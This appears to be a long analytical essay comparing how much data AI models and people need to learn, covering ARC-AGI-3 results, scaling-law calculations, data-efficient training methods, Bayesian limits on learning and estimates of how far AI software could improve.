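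The LessWrong post gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of real driving. Two years around the clock is about 17,500 hours, almost 600 times the 30 hours a teenager spends on lessons, but only a sixth of the 105,000 hours the teenager has been awake by age 18. Whether the machine seems to learn much more slowly than the teenager or more quickly therefore depends on whether the comparison counts only driving lessons or all waking hours since birth.

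In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Pedro Tsividis and colleagues tried giving a program some of the knowledge that people bring to a game. The program assumes that the world contains objects, that some of them pursue goals, and that things happen when objects touch. It works out each game's rules by testing possible theories against what happens in play. Across 90 simple Atari-style games, it learned about as quickly as people did, in minutes of play.

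Some commenters on the LessWrong post took this as evidence that people learn games quickly because of what they already know, rather than because they have a better way of learning. Others objected that the program isn't a neural network, so its performance isn't evidence of what neural networks could do. Unlike people, the program also received a list of the objects on the screen instead of having to find them in the picture, which gave it an advantage, and its theories used the same vocabulary of rules that the researchers had used to write the games. The result shows that the right assumptions can make a machine learn fast, but the researchers had to supply those assumptions by hand.

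### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems on puzzles people find easy, turned this kind of experiment into a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. It consists of original games, each with several levels, played on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experimenting. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. People who had never seen the games could solve all of them.

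The score depends on the number of actions as well as on winning. Under the rules published at the launch, a machine's score for a level is

(human actions ÷ machine actions)²,

up to a maximum of 100%, with the human figure taken from people playing for the first time. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores nothing. Only moves in the game count, so a machine can think for as long as it likes between them. The benchmark therefore measures how much experience a player needs, and ignores how much computation it uses.

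The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score at launch was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a different harness that included OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's prompt during the game. The 62.7% is the right figure to compare with other models' results, because those also came from the standard harness.

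Squaring makes the gain in data efficiency look larger than it was. If a machine finished every level with the same ratio of actions to people's, it would score 0.5% if it took 14 times as many actions as people, and 62.7% if it took about 1.3 times as many. The score would rise 125-fold while the number of actions fell only 11-fold. The real scores also include levels the machines never finished, so they don't translate directly into a measure of learning speed.

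The model was the same, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% came from the harness. The games can run for many moves, and a model that loses track of its earlier attempts has to relearn what they showed. With better handling of the prompt, GPT-6 Astra apparently needed no more actions than people on almost every level. This suggests the model could already work out the rules, and that much of the remaining difficulty was remembering them.

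### Learning, or knowledge from training?

GPT-6 Astra must have learned something during the games, because memorised answers wouldn't be much help. The foundation keeps the games it uses for scoring private, and a player has to discover each game's rules to win.

The model had already been trained on vast amounts of text, probably including many descriptions of games and puzzles. Developers can also train a model on practice games made to resemble a benchmark. This could teach it how to explore an unfamiliar game, which would raise its score without making it any quicker at learning other things. The people who took the test also brought a lifetime of experience. ARC-AGI-3 therefore compares experienced people with a trained model, which is fairer than comparing an adult with an untrained network. It measures how quickly each can adapt, but not how much data each needed to become adaptable.

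In *LittleLearner* (2026), Li, Zeller and colleagues tested more directly what training contributes. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens of material that an American child would meet by the end of fifth grade, at about age 11. They trained models from scratch on this material and matching models on unfiltered text. Then they tried to teach the models trained on the filtered text more by making them larger, giving them further training on maths problems, and putting examples in the prompt.

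All three methods improved the models' performance on material from the elementary-school curriculum but made little difference on problems that needed more advanced knowledge. Prompting these models therefore mostly brought out skills they had already learned in training. An 11-year-old, by contrast, can learn algebra from a few textbooks and a teacher.

The largest of these models had only 5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a system like GPT-6 Astra. Still, it is a reason not to treat a high ARC-AGI-3 score as proof that a model can learn any new skill as fast as a person. A game is short and uses ideas, such as objects and goals, that could have appeared many times in a model's training data. Learning a profession takes years, and the learner has to remember and build on earlier lessons. A model that works out a game from its prompt will have to work it out again next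 time, unless someone saves its notes or trains it on them.

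## Finding what accounts for the difference in data use

A language model trains on roughly 40,000 to a million times as much text as a person hears and reads. Some of that difference arises because developers want models to learn far more than any one person does, so they train them on dozens of languages, on law and chemistry, and on a large share of the world's public code. They also train models to predict every word, including surnames, dates and the clutter on web pages, and by 2022 language models were better at this than people. Nobody has measured how much of the ratio these goals explain. Models also seem to need more text than people do to learn the same things. People may have an advantage at birth, a bigger network or a better way of learning, and researchers disagree about how much each matters.

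### What a genome can store

Hundreds of millions of years of selection produced the newborn's brain, while a language model starts from random numbers. Some people therefore argue that evolution was the brain's pretraining and that childhood is only fine-tuning. If so, counting the words a child hears leaves out most of the data that shaped the brain.

Patel replies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Each of its about 3 billion base pairs is one of four letters and so takes 2 bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which allows a whole byte per letter.) Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapse strengths would fill at least 59 terabytes, about 80,000 times the genome's 750 megabytes. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body.

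A genome can still specify a great deal of wiring through rules. A rule that cells of one type should connect to nearby cells of another takes very little space and can wire up millions of neurons. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the "genomic bottleneck". He argues that it forced evolution to compress the brain's wiring into rules, which give animals many of their abilities at birth. These rules could plausibly specify reflexes, a layout for the visual system and a tendency to look at faces, but not a vocabulary.

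The genome holds about as much information as 1.5 billion tokens of text, at 4 bits per token. That is a ten-thousandth of a 15-trillion-token training set, so inherited facts can't replace much of the text. Inherited assumptions might replace much more, because an assumption can save a learner far more data than it takes to store. For example, the assumption that objects stay where they are is simple to state, but a learner without it would need many examples to discover it.

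In 2026, Lee and colleagues tried giving a language model this kind of structure. They first trained it on 160 million tokens of patterns from simple grid programs, each with its own hidden rule that the model had to work out to predict what came next. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one without this preparation, and did better than one that had started with 1.6 billion tokens of web text instead. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the layers that relate tokens to one another, which suggests that the model had learned a way of processing sequences. A prior without any knowledge of the world can therefore help with language, though the gain is tiny compared with the gap in data use.

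Evolution may also have supplied goals. Patel cites an interview in which neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued that evolution's more important discovery was the brain's loss functions, the signals that determine what learning improves. Hunger, pain, curiosity and social approval would then steer a child towards useful experience. Artificial curiosity helps machines in games where rewards are rare. DeepMind's Agent57, which rewarded itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score in all 57 games of an Atari test. But it needed far more play than any person could manage, so it is stronger evidence that curiosity helps exploration than that curiosity explains human data efficiency. Byrnes, who has written at length about the brain's reward signals, doubts that they account for much of the gap.

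Patel's second reply to the evolutionary argument is that if the gap came only from evolution's head start, it should close once a model has finished pretraining. Yet AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill, and a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a practice problem that a student would try once or twice. Patel doesn't measure the gap that remains after pretraining, and it doesn't exist for every kind of learning, since trained models can learn quickly from a prompt. It seems largest for skills that a model has to keep after the conversation ends.

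### How much data a larger model would save

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts current frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Bigger models need less data to reach the same level of error, so part of the brain's advantage could simply be its size. A scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs, can estimate how large a part. The best known comes from DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model:

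L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from having too little data. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the training runs.

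Let r be the parameter term divided by the data term. Together, the two terms equal (1 + r) × B/D^b. An infinitely large model has no parameter term, so it can have a larger data term and still make the same total error. The amount of data it needs, D′, satisfies

B/D′^b = (1 + r) × B/D^b,

which gives a saving of

D/D′ = (1 + r)^(1/b).

The value of r depends on how the developer divided the training compute between parameters and data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so with the same compute, a model with 1% more parameters has to train on about 1% less text. A "compute-optimal" model uses the division that gives the lowest error. At that division, the effects of these two small changes on the error cancel out, so a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b, and r = b/a. The 2022 study found a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, so r is about 0.82 and the saving is 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

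This is evidently why Patel says that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data a model needs only by "a factor of ~10". A compute-optimal model with 20 times as many parameters, which is Patel's ratio of the brain's synapses to a model's parameters, would need only about 4.5 times less data. He concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve from current models.

Many models aren't compute-optimal, though. Developers often train a small model on extra text because small models are cheaper to run. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) found that the median model with 1 to 10 billion parameters is trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. Its parameter term is twice its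 data term, so an infinitely large model could match it with 55 times less data.

The formula itself may also be wrong, because it treats the two kinds of error as independent, which implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on limited text and found that the larger models gained more from extra text. Huang and colleagues prefer a formula in which the error depends mostly on whichever is scarcer, parameters or data. They found that simply adding the two terms made the fitting error about three times as large.

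The table shows the saving from an infinitely large model under three versions of the law. The second uses constants from a 2024 re-analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues, who corrected the original fit.

| Scaling law | Saving for a compute-optimal model | Saving for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 8.5 times | 55 times |
| Chinchilla, corrected in 2024 | 7 times | 170 times |
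| Huang and colleagues | 5 times | 210 times |

Patel's argument holds for a compute-optimal model, since the newer laws make the saving smaller. It is too strong for a small model trained on extra text, because much of that text only makes up for the model's small size. But even a 210-fold saving would leave the small Llama needing about 70 billion tokens, 700 times BabyLM's 100 million words. All these figures are long extrapolations. Huang and colleagues fitted their law to models with fewer than 300 million parameters and checked it on one with 778 million.

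Model size may matter more in self-driving cars, where the model has to fit on a computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. The LessWrong post that compared teenage drivers with self-driving systems argues that this difference in size is probably a main reason the cars need so much data. If so, a larger computer in the car would reduce the number of miles of driving data needed, but no one has published a test of this.

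### Getting more from the same text

The Chinchilla law describes models that see each piece of text once, so it may be of little use for predicting what is possible when text is scarce.

The simplest alternative is to train on the same text several times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which the first four passes were worth almost as much as the same amount of new text. Further passes helped noticeably up to about 16 and stopped helping at around 40. With too many passes, a model begins to overfit, memorising particular sentences instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Larger models overfit faster, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), so simply combining more parameters with more repetition doesn't work.

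In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues looked for ways around this. They limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text but did not limit computation. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay fixed this problem. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a pattern supported by only a few examples tends to fade. With up to 30 times the usual amount, performance kept improving as models got larger. The researchers estimated that the ordinary method would need 2.29 times as much text to match the best possible model trained this way.

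They saved more by training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. The models pick up partly different patterns, so the average predicts better than any single model. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the ordinary method would with 3.75 times as much text. The researchers estimated that infinitely many models of infinite size would raise this to 5.17 times. With more text, their fitted curves fall at almost the same rate under every method, so the saving should stay roughly constant. This gives Patel some support, because it suggests that such methods shift the existing curve without making it steeper.

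Kim and colleagues reported a much bigger data saving, 17.5-fold, when they trained an existing Llama model further on mathematics. Eight averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens beat one trained on 73 billion. However, the larger run kept its original training settings, and the Llama model had already learned from trillions of tokens, so the result can't be compared directly with a child's learning.

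*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest data saving so far for models trained from scratch. They trained a network with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, about as many words as BabyLM allows for a childhood. Their method saves many versions of the network during training, trains each new version partly on the previous one's predictions, and combines the versions at the end. It matched a simple open-source training recipe that used 12.9 times as much text, though averaging eight separately trained models already gave a tenfold saving. The resulting model was still weak, scoring 49% on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions on which guessing would score about 25%.

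Computers can also generate new training text from existing text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model rewrote each document up to 32 times, which helped as much as having 1.48 times as much original text. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting a written explanation of how each piece follows from the one before raised this to 1.80 times. The Llama model had already trained on 15 trillion tokens, so some of the gain may come from what it already knew, though the researchers don't think that explains all of it.

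Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining (Yang et al., 2025) mostly avoids this problem. It finds pairs of related documents in the training text, trains a model to write one from the other, and uses that model to write more training text. For models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much unique text would have given. The only outside help was a separate model that found the related pairs.

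Other changes save less data. Xu and colleagues had their models predict each passage a second time with random words hidden, which helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. Huang and colleagues fed the model's final internal state for each token into the input for the next, which reduced the text needed by up to 47% for a model of a given size. But a somewhat larger ordinary model trained with the same compute did slightly better.

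Multiplying the largest of these savings gives a generous upper limit on how much of the gap size and known methods could explain. Taking 8.5 for size, 12.9 for combining models and 1.8 for rewriting gives about 200. The true figure is probably lower, because the savings from larger models and from combining models partly overlap. Even a 200-fold saving would only reduce a gap of 40,000 to 200, and a gap of a million to 5,000. Less of the gap remains unexplained for the small Llama, because its size accounts for a factor of 55 to 210. Its training set is 150,000 times BabyLM's limit, and the same multiplication, with that factor in place of 8.5, would reduce this to between 30 and 120. How much of the gap remains unexplained therefore depends heavily on which model the forecaster starts from.

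Nearly all of these savings require extra computation. The best q0 result took 960 passes, so the networks processed 96 billion tokens to save about 1.2 billion tokens of new text.

### Practising in imagination

Better use of text can't help much with skills that people learn by doing. For those, the most promising method is model-based reinforcement learning, which EfficientZero V2 used to learn Atari games from two hours of play. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's Dreamer 4, published in 2025, shows how far this can go in the video game Minecraft. Its training had three stages:

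- It learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play to predict the next images on the screen, given what the player did with the mouse and keyboard.
- It learned from the same recordings to imitate the players, and to recognise the events that counted as progress.
- It played out long sequences in its own predictions and adjusted its behaviour towards actions that led to rewards.

Dreamer 4 was the first program to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recordings, without playing the real game during training. Obtaining diamonds takes thousands of steps in the right order. Dreamer 4 did much better than earlier programs that imitated players from 100 times as much data. It needed records of the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours of video, and it learned most of what it needed about how the game responds to actions from the remaining video alone. A child who watches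 other people before trying something is in a similar position.

A hundredfold saving is far larger than any of the savings on text, but it was measured in one game with fixed rules, and relative to another machine rather than a person. A new human player doesn't need 2,500 hours to find a diamond, although people already know what a pickaxe is for. Driving is another reason for caution. Waymo and Tesla already train their systems in learned simulations, yet they still collect vast numbers of miles. The LessWrong post attributes this to the small computers in the cars.

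Language models mostly don't learn this way. After pretraining, companies improve them through real attempts at mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check each answer. Imagined practice offers little advantage when real attempts are so quick. It could help much more with laboratory work or running a business, where an attempt may take weeks, but nobody has built a predictive model of the world broad enough for that kind of training.

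People also choose some of their own data. To find the point in a list of 1,000 items where the answer changes from yes to no, a learner who can pick which item to check next needs about ten checks, because each one halves the possibilities. A learner given examples in random order would need hundreds. A child who asks "why?" or tries out a word they're unsure of on a parent has some of the same advantage, while a language model in pretraining is trained on whatever text comes next. No experiment has shown how much of the gap in language data this explains. BabyLM's entrants gained little from putting easy text first, but that only changed the order of the examples and didn't let the model choose them.

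The brain may also have a better rule for changing its connections. Language models use backpropagation, which traces an error back through every layer to work out how each parameter contributed to it. Neurons almost certainly don't do this in the same way, but neuroscientists' proposed alternatives generally work less well on computers. These alternatives show that a brain could learn without backpropagation, but not that its rule needs less data.

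### Three views of what is missing

The LessWrong post argues that most of the apparent gap disappears after accounting for people's earlier learning, senses and brain size, and for methods that developers have had little reason to use. It attributes the rest to a few partly understood components, such as models of the world, replay of old experience and continued learning after training, each of which would save data by using more computation. The post therefore predicts that training a human-level AI would take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer graphics chip.

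Patel thinks people learn in a fundamentally different way, since larger models don't close the gap in data use and neither the genome nor the senses seem to explain it. The text experiments mostly support him. Kim and colleagues estimated that even with unlimited computation, their methods would reduce data use only about fivefold. Their estimate doesn't cover model-based learning or systems that choose their own data, so it can't show that known ideas are insufficient.

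Byrnes believes the brain uses a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has discovered yet. He doesn't believe the brain is just an enormous language model, though he grants that the idea is consistent, because brains keep learning throughout life and the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. He also considers repeated text largely irrelevant to comparing models with people.

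Byrnes also thinks one gaming chip would be enough both to train and to run a human-level AI. He bases this mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does, so a different explanation of the data gap wouldn't refute his claim. He and the LessWrong post disagree about whether learning from less data necessarily requires more computation. With existing methods it usually does, but an undiscovered method might reduce both.

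One experiment that could help is to train a model on about as many words as a child encounters, using as much computation as a brain does while growing up. This has not been tried at full scale. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the largest q0 run used about 10^21 FLOP on 100 million tokens. Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain growing up is about 1,000 times that, or 10^24 FLOP. A leading AI company could easily afford this much computation, which is a five-hundredth of what Grok 4 took. If the model came close to an educated adult, the LessWrong post's explanation would look much stronger. If it stopped improving near the limit that Kim and colleagues predict, developers would have good reason to look for a different learning method.

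## Judging whether human learning is close to the best possible

If developers built AI that learned as well as the brain does, a forecaster would still want to know how much better AI could get at learning. That depends on how far people fall short of an ideal learner, which can't be inferred from their lead over current AI. People could learn far better than today's models and still miss most of what their experience could teach them.

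### What an ideal learner would do

An ideal learner follows Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, which in this setting is a probability for each hypothesis it considers. After seeing some data, it multiplies each probability by how likely the data would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ P(data).

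No other method predicts better on average, provided the prior is right about how often each kind of hypothesis turns out to be true.

That condition matters. Suppose a mint worker and a magician watch someone flip the same coin. The mint worker has handled ordinary coins all her life, so she starts as if she had already seen this one land heads 100 times and tails 100 times. The magician owns many trick coins, so he starts as if he had seen one head and one tail. For priors of this kind, applying Bayes' rule means adding the imagined flips to the real ones and taking the share of heads. After eight heads in ten flips, the magician puts the probability of heads on the next flip at 9/12, or 75%, and the mint worker puts it at 108/210, or about 51%.

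If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the magician's estimate will reach 75% after about ten flips and the mint worker's after about 1,000. Both make perfect use of every flip, but the mint worker needs 100 times as much data. If the coin is fair, the mint worker is right before the first flip, and the magician may need 100 flips to get within five percentage points of 50%. We therefore can't say which of them is the better learner without knowing what coins they will meet.

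Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, avoids choosing a short list of hypotheses by including every computer program that could have produced the data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Even this prior isn't unique, because a program's length depends on the programming language. The choice of language stops mattering once there is enough data, but it can determine the answer when data is scarce.

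Solomonoff induction also needs unlimited computation. As Cannell notes in *Brain Efficiency*, a real learner can't test more hypotheses than its computation allows. At one FLOP per hypothesis, a brain's lifetime total of about 10^24 FLOP would be enough to test every program up to about 80 bits long, the length of just ten characters of text. A learner with more computation could test more hypotheses against the same data, so "the best possible" is defined only for a given prior and amount of computation.

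### Reasons to think people are near the limit

People seem to combine a prior with new evidence very well in some everyday guesses. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict a total from a single number, such as a film's final earnings from its earnings so far, or a man's lifespan from his current age. The researchers also collected real data on each quantity and used Bayes' rule to calculate predictions from it.

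The right way to extrapolate depends on the subject. Lifespans cluster around an average, so the best guess for an 18-year-old is close to that average, while the best guess for a 96-year-old is a few years above 96. Film earnings have no typical size. If the frequency of a total T is proportional to 1/T^g, and the film has earned t so far, the Bayesian guess for its total is t × 2^(1/g). With g = 1, the guess is double the earnings so far, however large they are. People's median answers followed the right pattern for most subjects, though they overestimated how long pharaohs reigned.

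However, those were the median answers of a crowd. Michael Mozer and colleagues (2008) showed that a crowd could produce the same medians even if each person remembered only a few examples. The original experiment also began after people had spent years learning how long men live and how much films earn. It tested how well they used that knowledge, not how much experience they had needed to acquire it.

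Natural selection would have strongly favored animals that learn from little experience. A young animal that needs ten encounters with a snake to learn to avoid it probably won't survive them all, and a long childhood takes more of the parents' food and time. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals. Such different animals would be unlikely to share a design if a much better one could easily have evolved.

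But the food an animal could find also limited how evolution could improve the brain. Great apes spend up to eight hours a day looking for food, and their brains have 20 to 40 billion neurons, less than half the human number. A change that helped an animal learn faster would have died out if the extra energy it used hurt the animal's chances of reproducing more than the faster learning helped them. Selection of this kind should produce the best learner that an animal's food supply can support, which may be well short of the best that anyone could build.

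Cannell offers a more specific sign of efficiency, which is that the brain has about enough storage for a lifetime of experience. He divides a life into 10 billion moments of a fifth of a second each, and assumes that an image from each moment compresses to about 100,000 bits. The total is

10^10 × 10^5 = 10^15 bits.

He estimates that the brain has 2×10^14 synapses storing about 5 bits each, which also comes to 10^15 bits, and says the match is "probably not a coincidence". Elephants and some whales also have large brains and long lives, as one would expect if evolution matched storage to lifespan.

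The match between visual input and storage depends on how much the brain compresses what it sees. Cannell's figure works out to 500,000 bits per second, but the corrected estimate for the two optic nerves is about 12 million, which would make the input 24 times larger than the storage. Even an exact match wouldn't show that the brain learns well, because a hard drive can be the right size for a lifetime of video without learning anything from it.

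Cannell also argues that deep learning and the brain improve with data and computation in the same general way, and that machines have roughly matched people at recognising images. He concedes that a large gap remains in language. If machines and people have converged, both could be near the best possible or far from it for the same reasons.

### What a falling apple can reveal

Yudkowsky thinks human learning is far from the best possible. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), he imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and people with Einstein's ability are common. Distant stars begin to flicker, sending Earth one bit per second. After about seven weeks the message totals 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte. Scientists notice that it nearly repeats itself at regular intervals, arrange it into a grid, and develop a theory that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space.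 To test their theories, they show talented students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. More grids arrive at ten-year intervals, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expect.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal Bayesian reasoner connected to a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that data limits what anyone can infer. One bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, so it takes about 20 bits to pick out one of a million equally likely theories. But even a short video contains millions of bits, and he objects to assuming that a limit must be close just because it exists.

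A story can't show that such a feat is possible, because the author decides what the scientists discover. The scientists in this story also do a huge amount of thinking. If a million of them spent ten years on each grid, their brains would do the equivalent of 3×10^29 FLOP to interpret half a megabyte of data, on Carlsmith's central estimate. That is about 600 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

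In 2023, titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pen name, checked the claim about the apple and accepted part of it. Two frames could reveal a solid object turning in three dimensions, and a third could reveal that its speed changes. A fourth is needed to test whether the acceleration is constant, because any three positions are consistent with some constant acceleration. But the benefit of further frames soon shrinks, and after 2,000 frames, one more adds almost nothing.

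The video can't show that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 3×10^-12 newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on each apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times as much. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in the 18th century, but he needed a ball weighing about 160 kilograms and equipment that kept out draughts. On a webcam, two apples fall side by side. A learner that prefers simple explanations might decide that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apples.

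The pictures give even less basis for inferring general relativity. Early evidence for it came from astronomers' measurements of a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and of the slight bending of starlight near the sun. titotal also reveals that the apple and grass pictured in the post are computer graphics, and that the programs that made them include neither theory of gravity.

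These objections refute the stronger reading of Yudkowsky's claim, that a few frames would be good evidence for general relativity. He wrote only that the reasoner would be considering the theory, which is much less impressive, since Solomonoff induction considers every computable theory before it receives any data. A theory is of little practical use until the learner has some reason to prefer it to its rivals, and sometimes only an experiment can provide that reason.

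A more modest claim still holds. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a forum post summarizing the story, mentions only principles like Galileo's, that the distance an object falls grows with the square of the time. By titotal's reasoning, a few more frames would be enough to work that out. People watched things fall for many thousands of years before Galileo did so in the early 1600s. His task was harder than it would be for someone with a webcam, since he had no precise clock and had to slow the motion by rolling balls down ramps. Still, the long delay suggests that people can miss simple patterns in what they see every day. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* makes a similar point about forecasting. Limited data and noise restrict how far ahead anyone can predict the weather, but this doesn't mean people are close to the limit.

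### Individual differences, slow thinking and crowded connections

People differ widely in how much they learn from the same lessons, so most of them can't be at the limit. In a 2014 study described in Scientific American, Emiliano Santarnecchi of Harvard Medical School found higher IQs in people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate areas. Direct long-distance connections take up space and use energy, which may be why evolution didn't give everyone more of them. The best learners show that the average person could do at least that much better, but not where the limit lies, because they too have human brains.

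Human thought and action are also slow. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech, estimates that people process only about 10 bits per second in anything they do. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and English text contains roughly one bit per character. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for people playing video games and solving Rubik's cubes. They estimate that the senses, however, gather about a billion bits per second.

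A machine without this bottleneck could process experience much faster, but it wouldn't necessarily learn more from each experience. If only 10 bits per second reach the parts of the brain that learn, a person reaches adulthood after learning from less than half a gigabyte of data, which makes human learning look very efficient. Cannell's match would also no longer hold, since the brain would have about 50,000 times more storage than a lifetime of input could fill. But the brain may learn from far more than 10 bits per second without people being aware of it, and nobody knows how much more.

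Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, has come to suspect that it is a better learning method than the brain's. In interviews in 2023, he pointed out that the largest language models had about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet contained far more knowledge than any one person has. Backpropagation might therefore store more knowledge in each connection.

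Hinton's argument is about connections, and a learner can use connections inefficiently while using its data very well. A person lives for about 2 billion seconds, so the brain has roughly 50,000 synapses for every second of life. With so many synapses, the brain gains little by storing knowledge in fewer of them, and it may do better to use the extra ones to learn more from each experience. Hinton could therefore be right about backpropagation even if the brain is close to the best possible at learning from little data.

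### Forethought's estimate for software

In its 2025 note on physical limits, Forethought estimated that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, the midpoint of a range from 9 to 15. The range adds 5 orders of magnitude for matching the efficiency of a human lifetime of learning to another 4 to 10 for going beyond it.

The first five come from comparing the computation in a human upbringing with the training compute of a future model. Forethought supposed that the jump in training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which gave GPT-6 10^29 FLOP. It then assumed that each of the model's operations would be as useful as one of the brain's. Training would therefore be less efficient than human learning by

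log10(10^29 ÷ 10^24) = 5 orders of magnitude.

This GPT-6 was a projection made in March 2025, well before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The projection also assumed an ambitious amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the supply of chips would allow training runs of 10^29 to 5×10^30 FLOP by the end of the decade. Forethought's later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) instead uses an AI that can fully automate AI research, and assumes that training it takes 10^28 FLOP, which reduces the gap to four orders of magnitude.

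For Grok 4, the largest known training run as of September 2025, the same calculation gives

log10(5×10^26 ÷ 10^24) ≈ 2.7.

Adding Forethought's 4 to 10 orders of magnitude brings the total to about 7 to 13. The table shows how the first part of that total changes with the estimate of the brain's computation.

| Training compute of the model | Brain's lifetime total: 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
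|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 5×10^26 FLOP | 4.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Later Forethought paper, 10^28 FLOP | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Forethought's note, 10^29 FLOP | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The recalculation treats Grok 4 as equal to a person, which it isn't in general. If a human-level model needs more training compute with today's methods, the gap is larger than 2.7 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's figure is also an outside estimate, and other companies may have trained larger models without publishing the details. The smaller number therefore shows how much of Forethought's five orders of magnitude came from expecting a very large training run, but it isn't a better measurement of the gap. By this method, a company that uses 100 times as much training compute adds two orders of magnitude to the estimated room for better software, even if its software hasn't changed.

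For the second part, the later paper lists seven ways in which a machine could learn more efficiently than a person.

| Source of the gain | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Training on more data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
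| Extending the differences that make some people smarter | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the lowest figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the highest gives 14. Forethought cut the upper figure to 10 orders of magnitude because some of the gains may overlap. It says the individual figures involve "a fair amount of guesswork". For example, it estimates that doubling a person's lifetime computation would be worth about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points would correspond to a factor of ten in computation.

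The first three gains, which come from giving the learner more or better data, make up 2 to 8.5 of the 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They would exist even if the brain made perfect use of its experience. The other four account for 2 to 5.5. Excluding the gain from communication, which helps teams more than individual learners, leaves about 1.5 to 4.5 orders of magnitude that bear on how well the brain itself learns.

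Gains in computation and data efficiency can conflict, as the largest item on the list shows. Forethought estimates that a person processes about 10^9 data points in 30 years. That is far too few for 10^14 synapses by Chinchilla's standard of 20 tokens per parameter. By the same standard, a much smaller network trained on more data could do as well with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less computation.

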